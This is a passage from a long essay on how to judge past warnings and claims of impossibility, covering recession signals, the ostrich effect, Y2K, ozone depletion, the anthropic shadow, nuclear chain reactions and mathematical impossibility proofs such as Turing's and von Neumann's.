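Both kinds of error are easier to count for one simple US recession signal, which appears when long-term interest rates fall below short-term ones. In 2018 Michael Bauer and Thomas Mertens of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco reported that the signal had preceded all nine US recessions since 1955, with one false alarm in the mid-1960s. It gave another false alarm in 2022. In October of that year, economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal also put the chance of a recession within a year at 63 percent, but the economy kept growing.

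An and colleagues suggest several reasons for the missed recessions. Forecasters may lack information, or they may fear that they would lose more from wrongly predicting a recession than they would gain from correctly predicting one. They may also be slow to absorb news, good or bad. Forecasters missed strong booms too, which fits this last explanation and suggests that complacency about danger alone does not explain the misses.

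An average forecast can also hide a minority who warned of a recession. If ten forecasters expect output to fall by 1 percent and twenty expect it to grow by 3 percent, the average forecast is growth of 1.7 percent. When the consensus missed a recession, some forecasters may therefore have warned of it and been ignored.

### Looking away from danger and looking for it

Psychologists have evidence that people avoid bad news. Niklas Karlsson, George Loewenstein and Duane Seppi (2009) found that Scandinavian and American investors checked their accounts less often after the stock market had fallen. They called this the ostrich effect and explained that investors avoid looking because a loss hurts more once they have seen the exact figure.

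Later evidence for the ostrich effect is mixed. Nachum Sicherman and colleagues (2016) used daily records of American retirement accounts and found that log-ins dropped by 9.5 percent after market declines. But Svetlana Gherzi and colleagues (2014) found that about 600 British investors checked more often after falls as well as after rises. The ostrich effect is also about attention, and an investor who avoids looking at a loss may have no doubt that it is real. The effect is therefore only indirect evidence that people disbelieve true warnings.

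Disaster researchers describe a related tendency, called normalcy bias, to assume that life will go on as usual. When planes hit the World Trade Center in 2001, many people in the towers talked to colleagues or gathered their belongings before they left, a delay that could be fatal. But most alarms in office buildings are false, so people who pause to find out more may be relying on a base rate that has usually been a good guide.

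There is also good evidence that people pay too much attention to threats. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed experiments in which the website Upworthy tested about 105,000 versions of its headlines on readers. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised its click-through rate by 2.3 percent. Daniel Fessler and colleagues (2014) found that people more readily believed statements about hazards than statements about benefits.

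The same people can overestimate some dangers and underestimate others. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked Americans how many people died from various causes. Respondents overestimated deaths from tornadoes and botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, and underestimated deaths from diabetes and strokes. People may worry too much about dramatic dangers and too little about familiar ones. If so, no single correction would suit every warning.

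### Duelling biases

People can cite the research on negative headlines to dismiss a warning, or the ostrich effect to defend it. Alexander described this kind of stalemate on Slate Star Codex in 2019, using the example of colonies on the moon. Supporters might be influenced by science fiction or aerospace lobbying, while opponents might dislike new technology or care only about the near future. Some of these supposed biases explain little. Saying that people oppose a technology because of "hidebound Luddite-ism" may only be a rude way of saying that they oppose it.

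Each side also tends to notice the biases that work against it. Alexander cites an experiment in which pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian viewers watched a video about the conflict that was meant to be neutral, and each group thought it favoured the other side. People who think a society worries too much will presumably see alarmism everywhere, and those who think it worries too little will see denial.

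It is also unclear whom to call biased. A person with a lot at stake has a motive to distort the facts, but may also know more about them. Alexander's examples include a tobacco executive arguing about the dangers of cigarettes, and a Jew arguing with King Edward about whether to expel the Jews from England. Few people would discount the second person's view for having too much at stake. Similarly, residents below a cracked dam have the strongest motive both to exaggerate the danger and to inspect the dam carefully.

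Besides measurable biases, Alexander makes exceptions for biases the listener doesn't know about and those for which a less biased source exists. Leaded petrol shows why these exceptions matter. In 1925 few people knew that Ethyl was paying Hayhurst, and knowing it would have given them a specific reason to discount his assurances. Independent research would have been less biased, but there was hardly any until the 1960s. Alexander thinks it is even more useful for people to look for their own biases, because they can then look for the best arguments on the other side. For example, someone who enjoys stories about foolish panics could read about asbestos, and someone who collects ignored warnings could read about saccharin.

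A 2.3 percent rise in clicks and a 9.5 percent drop in log-ins are not comparable, so measuring these biases does not show whether people worry too much. To learn which error is more common, researchers have to count false alarms and misses in the same field, and the answer varies by field. False alarms outnumbered misses in Finley's tornado forecasts, but almost certainly not in economists' forecasts of recessions.

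## Does a warning followed by no disaster count as a false alarm?

Sergeant Finley's tornado forecasts were easy to score because people could not stop a tornado from forming. Most public warnings are harder to score because people may act to prevent the disaster, the danger may arrive later than expected, or opinion may change about whether the outcome was bad. A researcher who marks every warning as false unless a disaster followed will therefore make mistakes, most of which will make warnings look less reliable than they were.

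### Averted disasters

The simplest mistake is to count a heeded warning as a false alarm, which makes warnings look less accurate as a society gets better at responding to them. Suppose 40 of 100 warnings are true, and a true warning is followed by disaster unless people heed it. If people heed 10 of the 40, the other 30 end in disaster, and the warnings seem to be right 30 percent of the time. If people heed 30 of the 40, the same warnings seem to be right only 10 percent of the time.

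Researchers can sometimes work out what would have happened if nobody had acted on a warning. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which production had instead kept growing by 3 percent a year. By 2065 that world had lost two-thirds of its ozone, and summer sunlight in the northern middle latitudes burned skin more than twice as strongly. The exact figures depend on the assumed growth, but the danger is not in much doubt, because scientists had measured the chlorine chemistry and seen the hole before the treaty took effect.

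The Y2K computer bug is much harder to classify. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems might read 2000 as 1900. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the worldwide cost of preparing at about US$300 billion, and other estimates go as high as US$500 billion. When 2000 arrived in New Zealand and Australia, the worst reported failure was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. We would expect so few problems whether the repairs had worked or had been unnecessary.

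Quiggin, an Australian economist who had publicly doubted the danger before 2000, tried to tell these explanations apart in *The Y2K scare* (2004) by looking at places that had made few repairs. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and a British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Eastern Europe had done almost nothing, and surveys had found many small American businesses unready. These places came through almost untouched, though they should have suffered badly if unrepaired systems were so dangerous.

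Quiggin also argued that people could have predicted this. Gartner, a consultancy that had done much to promote concern about the bug, expected 35 percent of the failures to occur during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in 2000. That implied roughly twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

Defenders of the repairs reply that Italy was not a fair test. The Conversation points out that suppliers released corrected software worldwide, so other people's preparations protected those who had made none. In the same way, an unvaccinated child in a vaccinated school may stay healthy even if the disease is dangerous. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that large firms in Italy and Spain had not ignored the problem, even though their governments were less active in public. Small firms had simpler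 systems and could write invoices by hand while they fixed a fault.

Quiggin answers that officials had justified the expense by saying organisations needed to check huge numbers of individual devices, which nobody could do for Italy from abroad. If Italy could safely rely on other countries' work, Australia could have done so too and saved much of its A$12 billion. He also rejects the idea that Italy escaped by being less advanced, because it had plenty of computers and old systems were supposed to be the most vulnerable.

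I find Quiggin's argument stronger for ordinary businesses. Shared software patches may explain why commercial programs worked in Italy, but they don't explain why so little else broke. The case for repairing critical systems is stronger. When Quiggin returned to the subject 25 years later in *Y2K*, programmers replied with faults they had found. One had worked on systems for laboratories that handled tests for millions of patients in Queensland, where a breakdown could have left urgent samples to spoil. Quiggin agreed that the repairs had succeeded in large organisations that depended on correct dates. The Y2K warning was therefore correct and heeded for some systems, but a false alarm for most of the others.

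The case also calls for care with claims that a disaster was averted. Quiggin observes that officials risked blame for doing too little but hardly any for doing too much, because the absence of trouble "could always be attributed to the success of the remediation program". The Australian government's main account of its programme ran to 17 pages and did not compare costs with benefits. An official's claim of success is weak evidence that the danger was real unless something, such as a comparison with an unprepared neighbour, could have shown that the precautions were unnecessary.

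### Warnings that come too early

In *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024), Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning about 250 mg and then 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

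Alexander objects to scoring each warning separately and counting the doctor as wrong three times out of four, because "maybe this will happen now" is not a failed prediction when the thing is going to happen eventually. The doctor never said that 100 mg would kill, only that nobody knew it was safe.

Suppose the doctor thinks the fatal dose is equally likely to be anywhere up to 2,000 mg. The risk from the first dose is then 5 percent and, if the patient keeps surviving, the risks from the next three are about 8, 14 and 33 percent. The risk rises partly because the doses increase by larger amounts, and partly because surviving a dose shows that the fatal dose must be higher. From the start there was a 75 percent chance that the first three doses would all be harmless, so the doctor's poor record is no reason to take the fourth.

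The example works well because every drug is fatal at some dose. In most disputes, people disagree about whether there is any danger at all. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten complained that some of Alexander's other examples assume the answer. Another commenter asked how many harmless doses it should take before the doctor admits that the drug is safe.

A third commenter replied with a calculation. Suppose you are 99 percent sure that something will happen, and think it equally likely to happen on any of the next 1,000 days. After n quiet days, the probability that it will still happen is:

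0.99(1 − n/1000) / (0.99(1 − n/1000) + 0.01)

This is Bayes' rule again. The probability of n days passing without the event was 1 if the event was never going to happen, and 1 − n/1000 if it was going to happen.

| Quiet days so far | Chance that it will still happen | Chance that it will happen on the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 98% | 0.2% |
| 900 | 91% | 0.9% |
| 990 | 50% | 5% |
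| 999 | 9% | 9% |

Quiet time is therefore evidence against a warning, but very weak evidence at first. The first 500 quiet days lower the probability by only one percentage point, while the last ten nearly eliminate it. The right-hand column is less intuitive. By day 990 the event is much less likely to happen at all, but if it does happen, it must happen within ten days. That makes the next day about 50 times as dangerous as the first, so 990 quiet days are a poor reason to relax.

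This calculation depends on the 1,000-day limit. If you had expected a one-in-a-thousand chance every day with no final date, you would still be 97 percent sure after 990 quiet days. Quiet days hardly count against a warning like that, so it is hard ever to score it as false. It is therefore fair to ask anyone who gives an open-ended warning what would show that it was wrong. A doctor could name a dose, but the question is harder to answer when nobody has experience of anything comparable.

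One commenter suggested looking at who is giving the warning. If the same person keeps making the same prediction, perhaps it is not coming true. If one person makes it, then two, then ten, the event may be getting closer. This inference is reasonable if the ten people reached their views independently, but alarm also spreads this way during the "Rising Panic" stage of Grady and Castro's cycle.

Even when each warning is very probably empty, the risk of ignoring all of them can add up. Another commenter guessed a 20 percent chance that one of Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats over Ukraine would lead to a nuclear attack, spread evenly over 200 threats. After 136 empty threats, the chance that the next one is real is still only about 0.1 percent. But on those figures, ignoring all 64 remaining threats means accepting a risk of about 7 percent.

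### Warnings that came true and stopped mattering

Some warnings look false only because we like what happened. Charles II's ban on coffee houses caused such an outcry that he withdrew it within days, and the talk he feared continued. In July 1789, Camille Desmoulins called a Paris crowd to arms outside the Café de Foy, and two days later another crowd stormed the Bastille. The kings who worried about coffee houses now seem foolish largely because most people today are on the side of the revolutionaries. (We can't be sure that coffee houses made much difference, since the rebels could presumably have met somewhere else.)

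*The Doomers Were Right* (2025), a LessWrong essay by the pseudonymous writer Algon, makes a similar argument about many past alarms. People often mock critics of earlier technologies for fearing changes that did occur. Plato has Socrates tell a story in which a king predicts that writing will make people forgetful, because they will stop exercising their memories. Few people today can recite a long poem by heart, so the king had a point. We don't count this as a disaster because we value books more than the skill we lost.

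One could object that a change in values is not a harm. Devout eighteenth-century Americans might have been appalled by how secular their country has become, but most Americans today aren't. If we judged warnings by the values of the people who gave them, nearly every complaint about moral decline would count as a true warning, and the number of true warnings would be a poor measure of danger.

That objection is a good one, but scoring by present-day values is also a problem, because people who live after a change can't judge it neutrally when it helped to form their tastes. One partial check is whether people who grew up with a technology still dislike it. Many people who have never known a world without nuclear weapons would gladly be rid of them, so habit can't explain all approval of new technology.

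Some of the harms were also real by anyone's standards. Handloom weavers in early nineteenth-century Britain feared that machines would ruin their trade, and their wages collapsed over the next few decades. The warning was true for the weavers who had to decide whether to believe it, even if later generations do not mind the outcome because they have cheap cloth and did not lose their livelihoods.

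How we should score such cases therefore depends on what we want to predict. We should count the warnings about writing and looms as true if we want to predict whether a new technology will have the effects its critics describe, but as false if we want to predict whether our grandchildren will wish the technology had never existed.

### Misremembered scares and changing verdicts

A list of false alarms can also include fears that few people shared. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* that Britain could not keep increasing its use of coal. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), the fear that industrial civilisation would run out of coal was well known among intellectuals but made almost no impression on the public, so it is a poor example of mass panic. Jevons was also partly right, since British coal production peaked in 1913,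 but other fuels were available by the time it declined.

Global cooling, one of two stock examples Astral Codex Ten mentions, is a better-known case. In April 1975 Newsweek published "The Cooling World", an article that described threats to the food supply. Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck (2008) later searched the scientific literature from 1965 to 1979 for papers on where the climate was heading. They found 7 that pointed to cooling, 44 to warming, and 20 that took neither side.

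Global cooling was a false alarm in the newspapers, but among scientists it was a minority view, and 86 percent of the papers that took a side correctly predicted warming. A sceptic who uses the episode to show that climate scientists cannot be trusted is counting newspaper stories when the relevant count is scientists' predictions. Some of the cooling papers also relied on a real effect. Pollution particles reflect sunlight, and they have offset part of the warming from greenhouse gases.

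Whether other warnings count as false alarms depends on when we check. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. That did not happen, in large part because of new varieties of wheat and rice. But Ehrlich can't claim that they averted the disaster, because he had said it would happen despite any crash programme begun by 1968.

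Many people remember a bet about metals better than the prediction. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich and two colleagues that five metals of their choice would be cheaper in ten years, after allowing for inflation. Ehrlich's group chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. All five became cheaper, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

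Simon was lucky in the decade his bet covered. The historian Paul Sabin reports in *The Bet* (2013) that economists reran the wager for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 63 percent of the time. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run until 2011. But the economist Mark Perry found that an index of commodity prices fell between 1934 and 2013. A researcher could therefore score the warning that metals would become scarcer as true or false by choosing the dates. Metal prices were also a poor test of whether people would have enough to eat, and the famine prediction was false whichever dates are used.

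### Disasters that leave no survivors

If a warning of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to record it, so every such warning in the history books has to be a false alarm. Cold Button Issues' blog post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* concludes that the long record of failed prophecies should not reassure us, and "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job".

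*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that survivors who rely on their own past will underestimate the danger of a catastrophe. The title refers to the possible past catastrophes that nobody could look back on. In one example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of occurring in a million years, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Out of 100 such histories, 50 have no eruption, 5 have an eruption that people survive, and 45 have no people left. Survivors will find an eruption in only 5 of their 55 histories, or one in eleven, while the true chance is 5.5 times as high. Ćirković and colleagues thought that if an event would certainly kill everyone, the historical record should give us no confidence about its probability.

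Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The figure of 5.5 comes from starting with the true chance and working out what survivors would see. Survivors have to reason in the other direction, from what they see to the true chance. Their survival, which is a given in the calculation, is also evidence that eruptions are rare, because they were more likely to survive if that is so.

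Thomas argues that these two effects cancel out, and they do in a small example. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either one in two or one in eleven, and we initially think these equally likely. People have survived eleven periods and find traces of one eruption.

- Surviving for so long is about 281 times as likely if the chance is one in eleven.
- Given that they survived, finding exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely if the chance is one in two. This is the effect behind the anthropic shadow.
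- Dividing 281 by 3.9 shows that the evidence as a whole favours the lower chance by about 72 to 1.

One head in eleven coin tosses would favour a one-in-eleven chance of heads over a one-in-two chance by the same factor. Once we know how many eruptions there were, their deadliness makes no difference.

Thomas makes the same point with a dog that sometimes barks when a coin lands heads. If the owner already knows how many heads there were, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. One objection is that the owner would still have existed if the dog had barked, whereas we would not exist after a fatal eruption. To answer it, Thomas imagines a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth, and who knows everything relevant that we know about Earth's history. The Martian should estimate the risk from the record in the usual way. We know only one thing the Martian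 doesn't, which of the two we are, and that seems to have no bearing on volcanoes. Thomas expects this part of the argument to remain controversial, because philosophers disagree about how to reason when chance determines how many observers exist, but I find it convincing.

If Thomas is right, humanity's survival for about 200,000 years is strong evidence that natural extinction risks are low. It supports an annual risk of one in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a risk of seven in 100,000. Failed prophecies of extinction would also count against the people who made them. But survival is informative only about long-standing dangers, so it provides very little evidence about a new one.

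The anthropic shadow cannot be used to defend most of the warnings that people call false alarms. Ćirković and colleagues mainly considered natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, whose frequency people estimate from traces on Earth. If saccharin had caused cancer or Y2K had shut down the power grid, plenty of people would have survived to record the harm.

### How far recoding moves the count

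As with DDT, many of the doubtful cases contain several claims, only some of which were true.

| Past warning | Claim that proved false | Claim that proved true or has good support |
|---|---|---|
| Y2K | Countries that prepared little would suffer widespread failures | Some critical systems would have failed without repairs |
| Coffee houses | Coffee would ruin those who drank it | Coffee houses would help people to organise against kings |
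| Global cooling | The world was about to become much colder | Pollution particles cool the climate |
| Scarcity | Hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s | Most of the five metals would cost more by 2011 |

A writer can take all four verdicts from the middle column to collect false alarms, or from the right-hand column to collect true warnings, without getting any facts wrong.

Suppose a researcher has a fair sample of 100 past warnings. Twenty were followed by disaster, 50 were clearly unfounded, and 30 were followed by no disaster but are doubtful for one of the reasons above. The share of true warnings is 20 percent if the researcher counts all 30 doubtful cases as false, and 50 percent if they all count as true. Leaving them out gives 29 percent, but this assumes that the doubtful cases were true as often as the clear ones.

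A larger sample would not solve this. With 100 cases, the figure of 20 percent has a margin of error from chance of about eight percentage points either way, and 1,000 cases would reduce that to about two and a half. But if three in ten of the new cases were also doubtful, the gap between the lowest and highest possible share would still be 30 points. The only way to narrow that gap is to investigate the doubtful warnings one at a time, as Quiggin did when he asked what had happened in Italy.

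## How often have claims of impossibility held up?

Officials can also answer a warning by declaring that the danger is impossible. The weight that answer deserves depends partly on how often claims of impossibility have held up, but nobody has made the count that Alexander asked for. A single overall figure would be of little use anyway, because it would combine expert judgements, mathematical proofs and unproved conjectures about limits, which fail for different reasons. Proofs seem to fail much less often than the other two.

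### Expert judgement

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech in The Times the next day. He then thought of a way to get power from atoms. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction would spread by itself.

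Rutherford had good grounds for his claim. Physicists were then splitting atoms by firing protons at them. Protons and atomic nuclei both carry a positive charge, so they repel each other and hits are rare. Each hit released more energy than the proton had brought, but the experiment as a whole used far more than it produced, and that is still true of this method. His mistake was to conclude that no other method could produce useful power either. The year before, James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's own laboratory. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them.

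Szilard had only an idea, and he didn't know which element would work, though people often tell the story as if the impossible was achieved in a day. He and Walter Zinn saw uranium give off the extra neutrons needed for a chain reaction in March 1939, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942. Rutherford would have been right if he had said that nobody would get power from atoms within five years. He may not even have believed his stronger claim. The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford had privately advised a senior British official, Maurice Hankey, to keep an eye on the subject.

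A second nuclear example is more relevant to warnings, because the claim of impossibility was a reply to one. By 1940 newspapers were speculating that uranium experiments at Columbia University might blow up New York. In May of that year Scientific American published Jean Harrington's article "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", which described a French experiment in which a chain reaction started in a large mass of uranium under water and then died out. Harrington reported the French physicists' caution that this was perhaps true only under the conditions of their experiment, but added that most scientists thought it very likely true in general.

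Those conditions determined whether a chain reaction would die out or grow. Suppose each fission sets off k others on average. If k is 0.8, one fission leads to 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …, or five in total counting the first, and the chain dies out. If k is 1.05, the hundredth generation has about 130 fissions and the chain is still growing. The French arrangement had a k below one, but that didn't show that every arrangement would. Fermi's reactor in Chicago needed a k of only about 1.0006.

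Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *Anthropic Shadow*, discusses the article in a blog post that borrows its title, *Don't Worry – It Can't Happen*. In the experiment, the neutrons were too fast to split many more atoms. Engineers could slow them down with another material, as they did in the reactor, or choose an isotope that fast neutrons split readily, as they did in the bomb. Sandberg argues that people took solid evidence about known conditions and extended it to conditions that engineers could change on purpose. The French physicists seem to have understood this, since they had already applied for secret patents on both a reactor and an explosive in May 1939.

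Sandberg suggests that an impossibility argument works if nobody can change the conditions, or if the result extends smoothly to new ones. He lists relevance to the danger as a third possibility, but it is better to require relevance in every case. For example, a proof that water can't flow over the top of a dam doesn't rule out a crack.

Some impossibility claims about nuclear weapons have met this standard. In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller examined whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that at any temperature, hot air would lose energy through radiation faster than nuclear reactions could supply it, so a bigger bomb would not ignite it either. They still called further work highly desirable. None of the several hundred nuclear explosions in the atmosphere since then has ignited it. A less careful assumption failed in 1954. The designers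 of the Castle Bravo bomb thought that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6.

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke divided mistaken claims of impossibility into two kinds. In a "failure of nerve", experts have the facts they need but don't accept what follows from them. His examples include A. W. Bickerton, a chemist who argued in 1926 that nobody could ever shoot an object to the Moon. Bickerton calculated that each gram would need about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth, while the strongest explosive held less than 1,500 calories per gram. Both numbers were about right, but a rocket doesn't have to carry its burnt fuel to the Moon. His figures meant that each gram of cargo would need at least ten grams of fuel, which is a lot but possible. The Apollo rocket weighed about 60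 times as much at launch as the spacecraft it sent towards the Moon.

In a "failure of imagination", experts reason correctly from everything they know, but a vital fact is still undiscovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never learn what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed how to identify chemical elements from the light they emit or absorb. Rutherford's mistake was mostly of this kind. A competent listener could have caught Bickerton's error in 1926 by checking the argument, but that wouldn't have exposed Comte's. At most, a critic could have pointed out that Comte was ruling out every method of studying stars, including those nobody had thought of yet.

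### From anecdotes to rates

Popular lists of embarrassing denials have the same flaw as lists of past panics, because they include only the failures. Some entries are also spurious. Charles Duell, the head of the US Patent Office, probably never said in 1899 that everything that can be invented has been invented, and nobody has found good evidence that Thomas Watson of IBM predicted a world market for five computers.

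A list of correct denials would also be long, but people forget them because nothing happens afterwards to remind them. Most physicists were right in 1989 to doubt that two chemists had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They were right again in 2011, when an experiment in Italy seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light and the cause turned out to be a badly connected cable.

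Several people have scored complete lists of technology forecasts, which makes it possible to calculate a success rate. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that judges considered about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. The research group Arb scored the predictions of three science fiction writers for an essay Holden Karnofsky published in 2022. Leaving out ambiguous cases, about 47 percent of Arthur C. Clarke's predictions had come true, 44 percent of Isaac Asimov's and 24 percent of Robert Heinlein's.

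These scores depend heavily on how they are marked, as the counts of false alarms did. Admirers say 86 percent of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions were accurate, but a stricter marking of a list they rely on gives 7 percent. By the same standard, the physicist Michio Kaku gets 3 percent.

Nearly all these forecasts predict that something will happen, so we have to reverse them to learn how denials would have fared. A pessimist who answered each of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts with "not by 2000" would have been right more than half the time outside computing, but only about a fifth of the time within it. On the strict marking, someone who contradicted every Kurzweil prediction would have been right 93 percent of the time. These results count against the first half of Clarke's law, that experts can be trusted when they call something possible, although futurists are not always the distinguished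 scientists Clarke had in mind.

The scores are much weaker evidence about the second half of the law. "Not by 2000" is easier to get right than "never", because an invention that misses its date may still arrive later. To test Clarke's claim, researchers would need a list of things that experts had called impossible, compiled before anyone knew the outcomes. Old surveys could supply part of this list. In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation asked panels of experts when various breakthroughs would occur and accepted "never" as an answer. Some panellists gave that answer for telepathy and for the control of gravity, and so far they have been right. Many of the denials in such surveys would still be undecided, however, because a "never" can be proved wrong at any later date.

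### Proofs that stand

In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for squaring the circle, trisecting the angle, doubling the cube or building a perpetual motion machine. The first three are ancient problems in ruler-and-compass construction. The Academy had no proof that any of the four was impossible, but it was right about all of them. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist William Gasarch recalls from a book by David Richeson that people knew for a long time that trisection was impossible, although they had no proof and no idea what a proof of impossibility would look like.

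Pierre Wantzel supplied the proof for trisection in 1837. Starting from a length of 1, a ruler and compass can produce only lengths that a person could reach by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Trisecting an angle of 60 degrees requires the length x = cos 20°, which satisfies:

8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0

No fraction solves this equation, and Wantzel showed that a cubic equation of this sort cannot be solved with square roots either. A similar argument ruled out squaring the circle in 1882, when Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

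These proofs are conclusive, but only for the tools they specify. Archimedes described a way to trisect any angle using a compass and a ruler with two marks on it. Anyone who says "nobody can trisect an angle" without mentioning the tools is therefore claiming more than Wantzel proved.

Alan Turing's 1936 result about computers is of the same kind. Suppose a program H could always correctly predict whether any given program would eventually stop on a given input. We could then write a program D that reads a program's text and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If H predicts that the program will stop, D runs forever. If H predicts that it will run forever, D stops. When D is given its own text, H's prediction must be wrong, so H cannot exist.

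A bigger computer doesn't get around the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity*, Turing considered a very simple machine and showed that more memory or more sophisticated steps would not enlarge the set of functions it could compute. But the proof rules out only a program that is right about every case. Programmers routinely use tools that prove particular programs will stop and return no answer for those they can't settle.

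Perpetual motion is a different case, because a physical law, the conservation of energy, forbids it. Physicists trust the law because it has survived every test, though a new observation could in principle overturn it. One seemed close to doing so in the 1920s, when atoms undergoing a kind of radioactive decay appeared to lose more energy than came out. Niels Bohr considered the possibility that energy was not always conserved. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle was carrying the missing energy away, and physicists detected that particle, the neutrino, in 1956. By then inventors had been proposing perpetual motion machines for centuries, and none had worked. Together with the tests of the law, those failures make the evidence against any new machine about as strong as it can be without a proof.

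### Von Neumann's theorem and Bell's objection

A correct proof can also fail to establish what people think it does. The standard example comes from quantum mechanics, which usually predicts only the probabilities of different results. Some physicists, including Einstein, suspected that the theory was incomplete, and that particles might have further properties, called hidden variables, that settle each result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published an argument that no such properties could exist, and for decades many physicists considered the question closed.

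An electron's spin shows how the argument works. In suitable units, measuring A, the spin along one axis, always gives +1 or −1, and so does measuring B, the spin along a second axis at right angles to the first. Quantum mechanics also includes the quantity A + B, which physicists measure by pointing the apparatus halfway between the two axes. The result is always +√2 or −√2.

Von Neumann assumed that the value of A + B must equal the value of A plus the value of B. Quantum mechanics obeys this rule for averages over many electrons. But if each electron carried definite values for all three quantities, the sum of A and B would be 2, 0 or −2, never √2 or −√2. Under von Neumann's assumption, electrons therefore can't carry such values.

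In a paper published in 1966, the physicist John Bell objected that nothing justifies this assumption for a single electron. A measurement of A + B is a third experiment with the apparatus at a different angle, and nobody performs it by measuring A and B and adding the results. A theory of hidden variables has to reproduce the rule only for averages. A simple model of the kind Bell had in mind does so. Suppose a laboratory prepares electrons for which A is always +1, and that they carry hidden values in these proportions:

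| Share of electrons | Value of A | Value of B | Value of A + B when measured | Sum of the first two values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1 | +1 | +√2 | 2 |
| 35.4% | +1 | −1 | +√2 | 0 |
| 14.6% | +1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns differ for every electron, but their averages are equal, and all the averages match the predictions of quantum mechanics. This is a small version of what von Neumann had supposedly ruled out.

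The philosopher Grete Hermann had made much the same criticism in 1935, but hardly anybody noticed. In 1952 David Bohm published a complete theory with hidden variables that gives the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics. Bell later wrote that he "saw the impossible done" in Bohm's paper. Anyone who relied on the theorem's reputation would have been wrong for 20 years about whether such a theory could exist.

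Scholars agree on the mathematics but still argue about who was at fault. Jeffrey Bub (2010) and Dennis Dieks (2017) hold that von Neumann meant to exclude only hidden variables that fit a particular mathematical framework, which would mean his readers applied his result too broadly. David Mermin and Rüdiger Schack (2018) reply that von Neumann did overlook the gap.

Bell published his own impossibility proof in 1964. It showed that no theory can match all the predictions of quantum mechanics if its hidden variables are local, meaning that a measurement in one place can't instantly affect a result somewhere else. Experiments since the 1970s have agreed with quantum mechanics. The proof doesn't rule out Bohm's theory, which isn't local. Bell's theorem has held up better than von Neumann's, partly because Bell made the crucial assumption, locality, part of the claim.

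Other well-known failures have followed the same pattern. Crystallographers could prove that no repeating lattice has fivefold symmetry, and most of them took this to mean that no crystal does. In 1982 Dan Shechtman found an alloy with fivefold symmetry. Its atoms formed an orderly arrangement that never repeats, so the theorem didn't apply. Samuel Earnshaw proved in 1842 that fixed magnets can't hold another fixed magnet stably in mid-air, but his proof doesn't cover a spinning magnet, which can float above a suitable base. Nobody has counted such cases, but valid impossibility theorems that people misapplied are much easier to find than accepted ones that turned out to be false.

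### How often are the proofs themselves wrong?

Published proofs do contain mistakes. Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was worried because researchers rely on long chains of earlier results that few people have checked. He still thought there was only a small chance that any of the field's great results had no sound basis.

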